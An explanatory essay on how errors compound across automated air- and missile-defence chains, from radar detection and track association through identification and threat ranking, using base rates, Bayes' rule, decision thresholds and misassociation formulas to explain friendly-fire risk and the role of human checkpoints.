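# How errors compound when automated perception feeds automated recommendation

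## The stages from sensor to recommendation and how their errors are measured

Many automated systems work as a chain of stages, each taking the previous one's output as its input. In air defence, sensors detect objects in the sky, software tracks and identifies them, and further software recommends which to shoot at. Driverless cars run a similar chain from cameras and laser scanners to the steering. Militaries use the term combat identification for establishing what an object is and whose side it is on. Failure can lead to fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993). The share was high partly because total deaths were so low.

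In a chain from sensor to recommendation, an object may get the wrong label, a track may end up on the wrong object, and real targets may be so rare that most alarms are false. Anyone who builds or relies on such a chain needs to know how these errors combine when nobody checks between the stages, and where a check would lower the overall risk.

### One aircraft through the chain

In a hypothetical case, a friendly transport aircraft is flying home to an air base defended by a ground-based missile battery, and an enemy bomber is in the same airspace. The transport's transponder, the radio that answers identification requests, has failed without the crew noticing.

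The first stage, detection, turns radar echoes into reports that something was at a certain place at a certain time. It can miss the transport or report an aircraft where there is only rain.

Tracking combines successive reports into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. The estimate can be poor, for instance just after the transport turns, and the system can lose the track if reports stop.

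Several radars may follow the same aircraft, and new reports have to be connected with old ones, so the system must determine which reports or tracks belong to the same object. This step is called track correlation, or association. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes an air-defence design in which each sensor supplies its own tracks and the software combines them into a single system track. Combining data from several sources in this way is called fusion. The typical mistake is misassociation, in which the system assigns a report, track or identity to the wrong object. If the transport and the bomber pass close to each other, the system may swap their tracks and attach the information it had gathered on the bomber to the transport.

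Classification assigns the object to a type, using the track together with evidence such as radar signatures or images. The type can be coarse or fine. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes the three levels used in Link 16, a military data network: a category such as air or land, a platform such as fighter, and a specific type such as F-16. The classifier might label the transport a bomber, or label it only "air", which is correct but not very useful.

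Identification is the decision whether an object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. It is separate from determining the object's type, because opposing sides can use the same equipment. In the Gulf War, Iraq had the same Soviet tanks as Syria and the same French-made aircraft as France, and both countries were allied against it. Part of the evidence for identification comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that sends a coded question to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The transport does not reply. *Avoiding Fratricide* points out that such systems identify only friends, because silence may come from an enemy, a neutral aircraft or a friend whose transponder is not working.

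How crews treat a silent aircraft depends on the rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when to use force. US Navy crews defending a carrier in wartime presume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show otherwise, because they could lose the ship if one attacker gets through. Pilots defending a wide area presume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly, because there are further layers of defence behind them. A transport with a broken radio could therefore be treated as hostile near the carrier and as possibly friendly elsewhere. An identification error can be either a friend taken for an enemy or an enemy taken for a friend.

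The software then ranks the threats in an ordered list. Roux and van Vuuren give two criteria: capability, meaning the harm an aircraft could do, and intent, which the software must infer from indirect signs such as speed, heading, altitude and radar emissions. A mistake puts a harmless aircraft near the top of the list or a dangerous one near the bottom. In their design, the ranking stage receives only tracks that earlier stages have labelled hostile or unknown, and it may treat them all as threats. Our transport, labelled unknown because it is silent, is flying straight at the defended base because it is stationed there, but its heading could be mistaken for a sign of hostile intent.

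Recommendation matches weapons to the ranked threats. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes a kind of system in which software uses each aircraft's threat value to propose engagements to an operator. *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026) simulates a simple form of the calculation. If the transport is 50 kilometres away and flying at 200 metres per second, it is 250 seconds from the base. An interceptor that takes 6 seconds to react and flies at 1,000 metres per second needs 56 seconds to cover that distance, so by the paper's formulas the engagement is feasible if the target is within range. The model then scores the pairing on the probability of a hit, the time left and the cost. An object's type affects the score through a coefficient, which is 0.2 for a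 small drone and 0.75 for a cruise missile. Its allegiance has no effect, because every object in the simulation is an incoming threat. This stage can pick a poor weapon or a poor moment, and it can also pick a suitable weapon to use against a friendly aircraft.

The last stage is action, in which an order results in a missile launch. A missile that misses or hits something other than its target is seldom the cause of fratricide. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, modern weapons almost always go where the crew aims them, and in the overwhelming majority of fratricides the crew was aiming at the wrong place.

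Some real systems merge these stages, and some send later results back to earlier ones. Farrell, for example, uses evidence of identity to judge whether a new track continues one that the system had lost. Errors in identity and errors in linking tracks can then cause each other.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a stage examines 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets, and flags some of them. The numbers are invented.

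| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of examined objects that are real targets, 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the stage correctly flags, 90 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags, 45 in 900, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, 90 in 135, or two thirds.

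People often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. In the table, the false alarm rate is 5 percent, but 33 percent of alarms are false, and the gap widens as targets become rarer.

Precision is the most relevant measure for the next stage, because a third of the 135 objects that stage receives are false alarms. It never receives the 10 targets that the previous stage missed. Raising the threshold for flagging an object would remove some of the 45 false alarms but add to the 10 misses. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes a similar tradeoff in casualties. Stricter safeguards against friendly fire reduce losses to friendly fire, but past some point they increase losses to the enemy by more than they reduce losses to friendly fire.

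### Own errors and propagated errors

Suppose the classification stage labels the transport a bomber. It may have misclassified a clean radar signature from the transport. Or track correlation may have attached the bomber's signature to the transport's track, in which case the classifier classified the signature correctly but the transport still received the wrong label.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, distinguish primary errors from propagated errors in driverless cars. A primary error arises in the stage itself, whatever the quality of its input. A propagated error occurs because the stage's input was already wrong. In their example of propagated errors, a camera delivers a very noisy image, so the detection software misses a car and the next stage gets the car's location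 wrong. At another moment, the software misses the car even though the image is good, which is a primary error.

Pan and colleagues stress that a bad input raises the risk of an error downstream without making it certain. Someone who sees only that the classifier labeled a transport plane a bomber cannot tell whether the error came from a bad input or arose in the classifier itself.

A calculation, again with invented figures, shows why the difference matters when fixing the system. Suppose one track in ten contains another object's data. The classifier mislabels 80 percent of the objects on those tracks and 5 percent of the objects on sound tracks. Overall, 12.5 percent of labels are wrong, with 8 percentage points coming from bad tracks and 4.5 from sound ones. Eliminating every error on sound tracks would therefore still leave 8 percent of all labels wrong. A laboratory test on clean data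 would measure only the 5 percent error rate and miss the errors caused by bad tracks.

Most public datasets do not record how an error in one stage led to an error in the next. Pan and colleagues note that existing datasets cover either single components, such as the camera images and laser scans in the KITTI driving collection, or whole vehicles, such as California's reports of test cars whose automated driving disengaged. They instead inject faults into a simulated car, adding noise to images or deleting laser points at chosen moments, and record what goes wrong in later stages. This lets them trace errors from one stage to the next, but the results depend on how closely the simulator resembles real roads.

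### Approval, veto and acting alone

Designers can place a person at the end of the chain in different ways. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, sorts them by who selects the target:

- A person must approve. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.
- A person may veto. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further input, but an operator can step in and stop it.
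- The system acts alone. Once somebody has activated it, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

The practical difference between approval and veto is that, if the person does nothing, the weapon fires only under veto.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly equates "human in the loop" with approval and "human on the loop" with veto. The same machine can operate under either. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement. When the article appeared, the White House had instructed the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days.

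Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may automatically acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, and time the shot. The operator must select the target, but the definition doesn't require anyone to have looked at the track, type or identity beforehand.

### Why a person at the end is not a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point between stages where a person or an independent process can stop an item, correct it or send it back. Roux and van Vuuren's air-defence design places people at two checkpoints. An air picture manager works on the output of the tracking software and can correct a track's type before the threats are ranked. At the end of the chain, a fire control operator sees the air picture, the ranked threats and the proposed engagements, and sends the order to fire. If the manager's correction leads to a friendly label for the transport,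 the transport is never ranked as a threat. If nobody corrects the type, the operator sees the transport listed as a threat with a weapon already matched to it.

Roux and van Vuuren's operator can usually override the manager, but there is less time to do so at the last stage, and less awareness of uncertainty. Roux and van Vuuren write that people who observe a situation directly get a feel for how uncertain it is, and usually lose it when the information comes second-hand. Farrell gives an example in which evidence identifies a track as an adversary's, but the track later becomes impossible to tell apart from a civilian's. Someone who reads the evidence without knowing this could make a catastrophic mistake.

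An approver can still catch the error. A flight schedule showing a transport due at that minute might be enough, because it comes from outside the chain. *Avoiding Fratricide* holds that breaking a chain of errors at any link can prevent the attack, provided the shooter gets correct information about the target. It cites a computer simulation of land combat in which either perfect knowledge of the tactical situation or perfect IFF alone eliminated fratricide. Real checks are imperfect, so the simulation doesn't show how much fratricide an ordinary check would prevent. It does show that different remedies can prevent many of the same cases, which is how the sellers of two remedies can each truthfully claim to prevent 75 percent of them.

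There are several kinds of evidence about errors in automated chains and the human checks on them. Researchers can calculate what follows from given error rates, but somebody has to measure those rates. Tests of automated chains measure them under conditions the testers chose. Experiments with human checkers show how judgement changes when researchers vary the machine's advice, though usually with less at stake than in combat. Accident investigators can trace one real failure from sensor to outcome, but this doesn't show how often similar chains ran safely. Records of systems in use come closest to ordinary operation, but they are often secret or lack a reliable account of what the targets really were.

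## How false alarms accumulate when real targets are rare

The simplest way to calculate how errors build up along a chain is to multiply the accuracies of its stages. If each of n stages is right with probability p, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ. Five stages that are each 90 percent accurate form a chain that is right 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a chain of 69 steps, each 99 percent accurate, is more likely than not to contain an error, but describes the formula as only a baseline.

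### When accuracies multiply

The formula holds if errors at different stages are independent, no later stage repairs an earlier error, and any single error spoils the result. Real chains often violate all three conditions. In air defence, for example, an air picture manager may correct a wrong type, and mistaking a hostile bomber for a hostile fighter may not change the decision to shoot.

Whether errors are independent matters more as the chain gets longer. Two stages that are each 90 percent accurate together get 81 percent of objects right if their errors are independent, 90 percent if they fail on the same objects, and 80 percent if they never fail on the same object. Twenty stages that are each 95 percent accurate get 36 percent right if their errors are independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent, depending on how much the errors overlap.

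Recent measurements come mostly from language-model agents, which carry out long series of steps and are easier to test in bulk than air defences. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 connected tasks involving simulated web services. Multiplying the models' success rates on single tasks gives an expected completion rate of 41 percent for the 20-task chains. The actual rate was 74 percent, excluding two environments in which no model finished a chain of that length. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covered only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, so some errors were harmless. The rest plausibly comes from failures clustering. Of the 169 runs that did all the work correctly but delivered a wrong final answer, 167 came from just two of the nine environments.

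The formula's estimate can also be too optimistic. The value of p usually comes from a test on clean input, which leaves out propagated errors. A chain may also survive one error but not several, and one error can lead to others. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain some of that drop. In an experiment they also cite, which avoids this problem, researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its own earlier work, and the model's later accuracy fell.

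People nevertheless use pⁿ to explain results after the fact. *Less Is More* (2026) compares ways of building a chatbot that answers questions about computer code. A version that worked through about five steps with tools got 25 percent of results right, against 58 percent for a simpler design. The paper notes that 90 percent accuracy per step would yield roughly 59 percent over the whole run, but says the experiment did not isolate this cause. The fit is weak evidence because some per-step accuracy will match any drop. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

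Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the exact overall rate if each stage's rate is measured on the objects that every earlier stage got right. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) comes close to this. It multiplies the probability of detecting and tracking a warhead by the probability of classifying it as a warhead, the reliability of the command system, and the probability that at least one interceptor hits. Only the interceptor shots are independent of each other. A warhead that the system misclassifies as a decoy gets through no matter how many interceptors are left, because nobody fires at it.

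Suppose the stages before firing succeed 95 percent of the time and each shot hits 80 percent of the time. Wilkening reports that designers hoped for roughly these rates against simple threats. One shot per warhead then destroys 76 percent of warheads, two shots destroy 91 percent, and four destroy just under 95 percent, which is the limit however many shots are fired.

A single accuracy figure is also misleading when targets are rare. If 5 tracks in 10,000 are hostile, a stage that calls every track harmless is 99.95 percent accurate but useless, because it misses all 5. The calculation therefore has to count detections and false alarms separately.

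### Precision after one stage and after two

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Among N objects there are N × b targets, of which the stage flags N × b × d. There are N × (1 − b) non-targets, of which it flags N × (1 − b) × f. Dividing the flagged targets by all flagged objects gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

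This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is easier to apply repeatedly with odds. The odds that a flagged object is a target equal the odds before the flag multiplied by d/f. This ratio, called the flag's likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable a flag is for a target than for a non-target.

In an invented air picture of 10,000 tracks, 5 are hostile. The first stage detects 99 percent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On average, it flags 4.95 hostile tracks and 99.95 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged tracks that are hostile, is about 4.7 percent. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 99, which raises the odds that a track is hostile from 1:1,999 to about 1:20.

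A second stage with the same two rates now examines only the flagged tracks. What it achieves depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first stage:

| | After the first stage | After an independent second stage | After a second stage that passes 80% of the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks still flagged | 4.95 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Harmless tracks still flagged | 99.95 | 1.00 | 79.96 |
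| Precision | 4.7% | 83% | 5.8% |

An independent second stage removes 99 of every 100 false alarms and loses very few real targets. If the second stage shares the first stage's errors, its approval adds almost no evidence that a track is real, because it passes 80% of the false alarms it receives along with 99% of the real targets, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

For a series of filters in which an object must pass every stage, the general rule is:

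overall detection rate = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

overall false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

These products are correct only if the stages' errors are independent given whether a track is hostile or harmless. Within each group, a flag from one stage must not change the probability of a flag from another. The stages will still tend to agree overall, because they all respond to real targets. If the errors are not independent, the rate used for each later stage must be its rate on the tracks that the earlier stages passed. In the example, the second stage's false alarm rate would then be 80 percent instead of 1 percent.

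Testing each stage separately would not reveal the problem. If the second stage were run on all 10,000 tracks, it could flag 80 of the harmless tracks that the first stage had flagged and 20 others, for a false alarm rate of 1 percent. A buyer who saw only the two test reports would expect a precision of 83 percent, but the actual precision would be 5.8 percent.

Whether independence is plausible depends on where the evidence comes from. In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a paper on identifying aircraft from several sensors, Ralston (1999) notes that an observer's eyesight should have nothing to do with whether an aircraft's transponder works. But a report from a command network may rest on an earlier sighting, in which case the same evidence counts twice. Ralston assumes independence anyway to keep the mathematics simple. In *An Investigation of the Effects of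 Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion*, a US Air Force thesis, Mindrup (2005) calls this assumption common in such models and reports finding little research on what happens when it fails.

A designer can also connect two stages so that a flag from either is enough. The stages' miss rates then multiply, instead of their false-alarm rates. Weiner and Rocklin (1994), in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, give the example of two independent layers of missile defence that each let through 10 percent of warheads and together let through 1 percent. But in the 10,000-track example, accepting a flag from either stage would raise the number of false alarms to about 199 and cut precision to 2.5 percent. The arrangement suits a defender who cannot tolerate a single miss and has interceptors to spare.

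### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

The classic statement of the base-rate problem for automated alarms comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) asks how good software must be to detect break-ins in a computer network's activity logs. The fallacy is the human habit of ignoring the base rate, which is how common something is in the first place. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

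Axelsson imagines a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66 percent. At that false alarm rate, a detector that catches 70 percent of intrusions still has a precision of 58 percent. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2 percent, even when the detector catches every intrusion. He concludes that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

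Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of detectors. Several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, while a few of the best came close to meeting it. Some of the tests used simulated traffic, so he left open whether the good results would hold on real networks.

The algebra holds for any alarm, but the size of the problem depends on the base rate, which Axelsson says he assumed, and on what counts as one object. He treats ten log records as one event, though an intruder who stayed for hours would leave traces in many more. Air defence has the same difficulty, because a false alarm rate of 1 percent could mean 1 percent of tracks or 1 percent of looks at a track. If software re-examines each track every ten seconds, and its errors are independent from one look to the next, a rate of 1 percent per look means that it will flag 45 percent of harmless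 tracks at least once within ten minutes.

When targets are rare, by contrast, a track that raises no alarm is almost always harmless. At the rates in the 10,000-track example, only about one unflagged track in 200,000 is hostile. This is mostly because hostile tracks are so rare, since even a track picked at random would be harmless 99.95 percent of the time.

Axelsson expected people to respond to low precision by ignoring alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes rules for waiting before responding.

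### Where to set the threshold

If most alarms are false, an obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before raising one. How much stronger depends on how rare targets are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Ralston works this out for declaring an aircraft hostile. The expected cost is lowest if the system declares an aircraft hostile when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds this cutoff:

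cutoff = (number of friends / number of hostiles) × (cost of wrongly declaring a friend hostile / cost of failing to declare a hostile)

The reasoning is that a declaration is worthwhile only when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it is likely to do. The formula does not include sensor quality, so better sensors produce stronger evidence but do not change how strong the evidence must be.

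Ralston applies the rule to four hypothetical sources: IFF, visual observation, a data network, and equipment that recognises aircraft types without their cooperation. IFF has two possible outputs and the others have three each, which makes 54 combinations. Multiplying the sources' likelihood ratios gives the strength of each combination. In his example, 90 percent of aircraft are friendly, so there are nine friends for every hostile, and declaring a friend hostile counts as nine times as bad as the opposite mistake. The cutoff is therefore 9 × 9, or 81, which means an aircraft must be at least 90 percent likely to be hostile before it is declared so.

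Only two of the 54 combinations are strong enough for the system to declare an aircraft hostile. It declares 13 percent of hostile aircraft hostile, and 0.06 percent of friendly ones. It labels most of the remaining hostile aircraft "unknown-assume enemy", which would not normally lead straight to an attack.

Now suppose that 99 percent of aircraft are friendly, which Ralston suggests might happen after several days of a successful campaign against the enemy's air force. The cutoff rises to 891. The strongest possible evidence, with no reply to IFF and all three other sources indicating an enemy, has a likelihood ratio of 270, which would make the aircraft only 73 percent likely to be hostile. The best rule with these sensors is therefore never to declare anything hostile. By the same formula, this is the best rule whenever friends make up more than about 97 percent of the traffic.

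A crew that keeps the old cutoff of 81 gets a different result. Per 10,000 aircraft, Ralston's figures imply:

| | 90% friendly | 99% friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft present | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hostile aircraft declared hostile | 128 | 13 |
| Friends declared hostile | 5 | 6 |
| Precision | 96% | 68% |

The system mistakes about as many friends for targets as before, but there are far fewer real targets to detect, so a larger share of its alarms are false. Its detection and false alarm rates have not changed, so repeating the original sensor tests would not reveal a problem. Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003 worked in these conditions, with friendly aircraft vastly outnumbering enemy missiles.

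A cutoff that is too high is also dangerous. A cutoff of 891 is suitable when 99 percent of aircraft are friendly, but if a large raid arrived and half the aircraft were hostile, no attacker would be declared hostile. The right cutoff would then be 9, if each type of error did the same harm as before.

Ralston's sensor figures are invented, and he expects real ones to be the hardest part of his method to obtain, because performance varies with range, altitude and viewing angle. The base rate would come from intelligence estimates, and the harm assigned to each kind of error would come largely from commanders' judgement. The calculation can't correct wrong inputs, but someone has to write them down to use it. A verbal rule such as "engage if two sources say hostile" also implies a base rate and the relative harm of each error, but nobody has stated them.

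A system can decline to label an aircraft friend or hostile. Mindrup adds a "non-declared" output for cases where an error is likely. Ralston also tries a version that identifies an aircraft only if it can keep each kind of error below 1 percent, and finds that with mediocre sensors it gives no answer much of the time. The work then falls to whoever has to deal with the unidentified aircraft.

### Passing on a label instead of a probability

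Ralston's system reduces its 54 combinations of evidence to five labels, from "hostile" to "friend". His tables show how much information is lost if the next stage receives only the label, again with 90 percent of aircraft friendly.

Two aircraft get the label "unknown-assume enemy". The first does not answer IFF, and none of the other three sources can identify it. Its likelihood ratio is still 7.4, because friends usually answer and usually appear on the network, and it is 45 percent likely to be hostile. The second also does not answer and cannot be identified by eye, but the network and the recognition equipment both indicate an enemy. Its likelihood ratio is 54, and it is 86 percent likely to be hostile. For a stage that receives only the label, the best estimate for either aircraft is 62 percent, the average for all aircraft with that label.

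No later processing can separate the two aircraft again, because the next stage receives identical input for both and can treat them differently only by chance. Processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source, a general result that information theorists call the data processing inequality. Telling the aircraft apart requires new data, such as another sensor reading or access to the original measurements.

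However, new data may not undo the damage. Suppose a later sensor makes an independent observation of each aircraft that is six times more probable for a hostile aircraft than for a friend. A stage with the full evidence would calculate combined likelihood ratios of 44 for the first aircraft and 324 for the second, and with a cutoff of 81 it should declare only the second hostile. A stage that started from the label would calculate 88 for both and declare both hostile.

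Passing on only a label loses nothing important if the next stage would treat every object with that label the same way and no further evidence is coming. Labels cause problems when later stages add evidence, or when the base rate changes and the cutoffs need to move. A likelihood ratio can be combined directly with the new base rate, whereas the label was assigned using the old one. The numbers have to be accurate, though, so that about 80 percent of the tracks a stage rates as 80 percent likely to be hostile are hostile. An overconfident number could mislead the next stage more than a coarse label would.

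Weiner and Rocklin calculated the value of passing more information from the first layer of a two-layer missile defence to the second. The first layer observes incoming objects in mid-flight and tries to tell warheads from decoys, and the second does the same near the target. They compared three designs, in which the first layer passes on no measurements, measurements only of objects it classified as warheads, or measurements of every object. Each design had to keep the share of warheads getting through to 1 percent.

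When the earlier layer passed no measurements to the later one, both layers needed sensors above a minimum quality. When it did pass measurements on and both layers detected every object, a good enough sensor in the earlier layer could make up for an arbitrarily poor one in the later layer. If the later sensor was poor, sending measurements only for objects the earlier layer classified as warheads worked nearly as well as sending all of them. It also required much less communication, because the earlier layer usually classifies only a small fraction of objects as warheads.

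## Why tracks get attached to the wrong object

Passing measurements from one stage to the next, as in Weiner and Rocklin's missile-defence designs, helps only if the receiving stage attaches each measurement to the right object. A radar report gives a position and a time, but usually doesn't identify the aircraft. The match is obvious when aircraft are far apart, but harder to find when they fly close together, cross paths or drop off the radar for a few seconds.

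### Predicting, gating and assigning

Track correlation repeats the same steps on every scan (one pass of the sensor over the sky). The software first predicts where each tracked object should now appear. If the transport was flying at 200 metres per second ten seconds ago, it should now be 2 kilometres further on. The prediction will be somewhat off because earlier reports were imprecise and the aircraft may have turned.

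The software then draws a region around each prediction, called a gate, where a new report could plausibly come from that object. The gate's size depends on the expected error. If the gap between prediction and report has a standard deviation of 100 metres in each of two directions, a circular gate with a radius of 300 metres will contain the object's own report about 99 percent of the time. Widening the gate catches more of the object's own reports but also lets in more from its neighbours.

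Finally, the software assigns reports to tracks. Nearest-neighbour assignment takes one track at a time and gives it the closest report. Global assignment considers all the tracks together and chooses the pairings with the smallest total mismatch, usually the sum of the squared distances after scaling each distance by its expected error.

Suppose the transport and the bomber are flying along the same line. The software predicts the transport at 0 kilometres and the bomber at 2, but their reports come in at 1.2 and 3.5. If nearest-neighbour software starts with the bomber's track, it picks the transport's report, which is 0.8 kilometres from the prediction, over the bomber's own, which is 1.5 away. That leaves the bomber's report for the transport's track, so the two tracks swap. If the software had started with the transport, it would have got both right. Global assignment doesn't depend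 on the order because it chooses the pairing with the smallest total squared distance. Here that is the correct pairing, with a total of 1.2² + 1.5² = 3.7, compared with 0.8² + 3.5² = 12.9 for the swapped one.

Some reports may fit no track. *Tracking Performance Evaluation* (Mori, Chang and colleagues, 1988) simulates missile-defence tracking software that splits an existing track in two if a leftover report is close enough to it, and otherwise may start a new track. If the report came from an object that already had a track, that object now has duplicate tracks. The software tries to delete duplicates later, but until it does, an operator may count one aircraft as two. If only one of the tracks carries the aircraft's identity, the other looks like a second, unidentified aircraft.

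### How crowding and position error combine

Mori and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that global assignment gives a track the right report on a single scan:

probability of a correct association = exp(−π × β × σ²)

Here β is the number of objects per unit area in the sensor's view. The position error σ is the standard deviation of the gap between prediction and report, and includes both the track's error and the sensor's. Since πσ² is the area of a circle of radius σ, the exponent is the average number of other objects inside that circle. On a flat map, an error of 1 kilometre and one aircraft per 63 square kilometres give an exponent of 0.05.

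The derivation assumes that objects are scattered at random with the same average density everywhere and that every track has the same error. It also assumes that the sensor detects each object separately, raises no false alarms, and that every mistake is an exchange between two tracks. In simulated scans of 100 objects, the formula closely matched the results when at least half of the associations were correct. In more crowded scenes, the simulated software made fewer mistakes than the formula predicted, but still too many to be useful. At an exponent of 0.05, a scan contained on average 1.9 two-way exchanges and 0.1 three-way ones, so about 4 objects in 100 received the wrong report, while the formula predicted 5.

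False alarms also raise the risk of attaching a track to the wrong object. In an extended version of the formula, each false alarm counts as much as two real neighbours. A neighbour's report usually fits the neighbour's own track, which helps global assignment place it correctly, but a false alarm has no track of its own.

Applied to the example, the formulas give:

| | Exponent | Correct on one scan | No mistake in 20 independent scans |
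|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| Twice as many objects | 0.10 | 90% | 14% |
| As many false alarms as objects | 0.15 | 86% | 5% |
| Twice the position error | 0.20 | 82% | 2% |

Doubling the position error quadruples the area in which the software could confuse one object with another, so it does more damage than doubling the number of objects. This error is largest when a track is new and based on only a few reports, and it grows with the time between scans. Like the pⁿ formula, the last column multiplies probabilities without accounting for how a mistake on one scan can change the odds on the next.

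### Two aircraft a known distance apart

The formula averages over neighbours at random distances. Areta, Bar-Shalom and Rothrock (2007), in *Misassociation Probability in M2TA and T2TA*, calculated the risk for two objects at a given separation. They measured the separation s in units of σ, so s = 1 means that the predicted positions are one standard deviation apart. If both tracks have the same error, the probability that global assignment swaps the reports is:

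probability of a swap = Φ(−s/√2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from the standard bell curve is below x. For nearest-neighbour assignment, they had to compute the probability of a wrong match numerically:

| Separation (s) | Nearest-neighbour: wrong | Global: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 24% |
| 3.1 | 6% | 1.5% |

In 1,000 simulated runs, the error rates were within 1 percentage point of these figures. Global assignment helps most at intermediate distances, because both methods are close to guessing when the objects are very close together and both work when they are far apart.

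The separation in metres can be misleading because a radar measures distance much more precisely than direction. The simulated radar had a range error of 10 metres and an angle error of one thousandth of a radian, which is about 141 metres sideways at the objects' distance of 141 kilometres. The objects in the middle row of the table were only 17 metres apart, mostly along the radar's line of sight. By the same formula, if those 17 metres were entirely sideways, global assignment would be wrong about 47 percent of the time instead of 24 percent.

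When the second object's track was built from 5 reports instead of 30, the nearest-neighbour method's error rate at the middle distance fell from 40 to about 27 percent. The less certain object's reports were more widely scattered, so fewer of them landed close to the well-tracked object. The global method's error rate hardly changed.

Matching finished tracks from two sensors carries a similar risk. In simulations by Areta and colleagues, each sensor had tracked the same two objects for 10 reports, and the objects were about 35 metres apart. Nearest-neighbour assignment paired the tracks wrongly 22.5 percent of the time, and global assignment did so 10 percent of the time. The simulations included no false alarms or missed detections, so all of these errors came from confusing two real objects.

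### When one wrong report leads to another

Mori and colleagues judge a track by its purity, the share of its reports that came from the right object. They estimate average purity by averaging the probability of a correct association over the scans. If that probability is 95 percent on every scan, the estimated average purity is also 95 percent, but only just over a third of tracks would get through 20 independent scans without a mistake. Most of the others would contain one or two stray reports.

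This measure was chosen because missile-defence software tells warheads from decoys by studying a series of reports from each object, and reports from other objects contaminate the series. The measure also counts a report as impure when two objects are so close that the sensor merges them into one report, because it is hard to separate what each object contributed.

A track can have high purity and still carry the wrong identity. Suppose a track's first report came from the transport and the next 19 from the bomber. In their simulation, Mori and colleagues treat whichever object supplied most of a track's reports as its true object, so this track would be 95 percent pure. But if someone identified the aircraft from the first report, the track would follow the bomber under the transport's identity.

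The software uses each report to update its estimate of the object's position and velocity, so a stray report from a neighbour pulls the estimate towards the neighbour. The software also calculates how large its own error should be, but it treats the wrong report as a good one and so underestimates the error. On the next scan, the gate is therefore in the wrong place and too small. The object's own report is more likely to fall outside it, and the software is more likely to take another report from the neighbour. If it picks the right report instead, the track may recover.

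Underestimating errors can do harm even without an earlier mistake. If every error were twice as large as the software calculated, the software could predict that 95 percent of associations would be correct when only 82 percent were. It would also treat ordinary disagreements between two sensors as signs that they were tracking different aircraft, and create duplicate tracks.

Mori and colleagues tried to model how one mistake leads to the next but could not obtain the probabilities they needed. From a few simulations, they tentatively concluded that this effect may be small in very crowded scenes, where a wrong report has to be close to the right one to cause confusion. In sparse scenes, mistakes are rare. The effect may therefore matter most at densities in between.

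### When a whole set of tracks is shifted

The errors described so far are random, so averaging more reports reduces them. A registration error is an error in a sensor's recorded position or pointing direction. It shifts all of that sensor's reports together, so collecting more of them doesn't reduce it.

*Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues, 2006) describes a ground radar that sends its tracks to an interceptor missile. The missile has to match them with the tracks from its own infrared sensor before it selects a target. An error in the missile's estimate of its position or pointing direction can appear as a constant offset between the two sets of tracks, so the missile has to align them before it can pair the tracks that belong to the same object.

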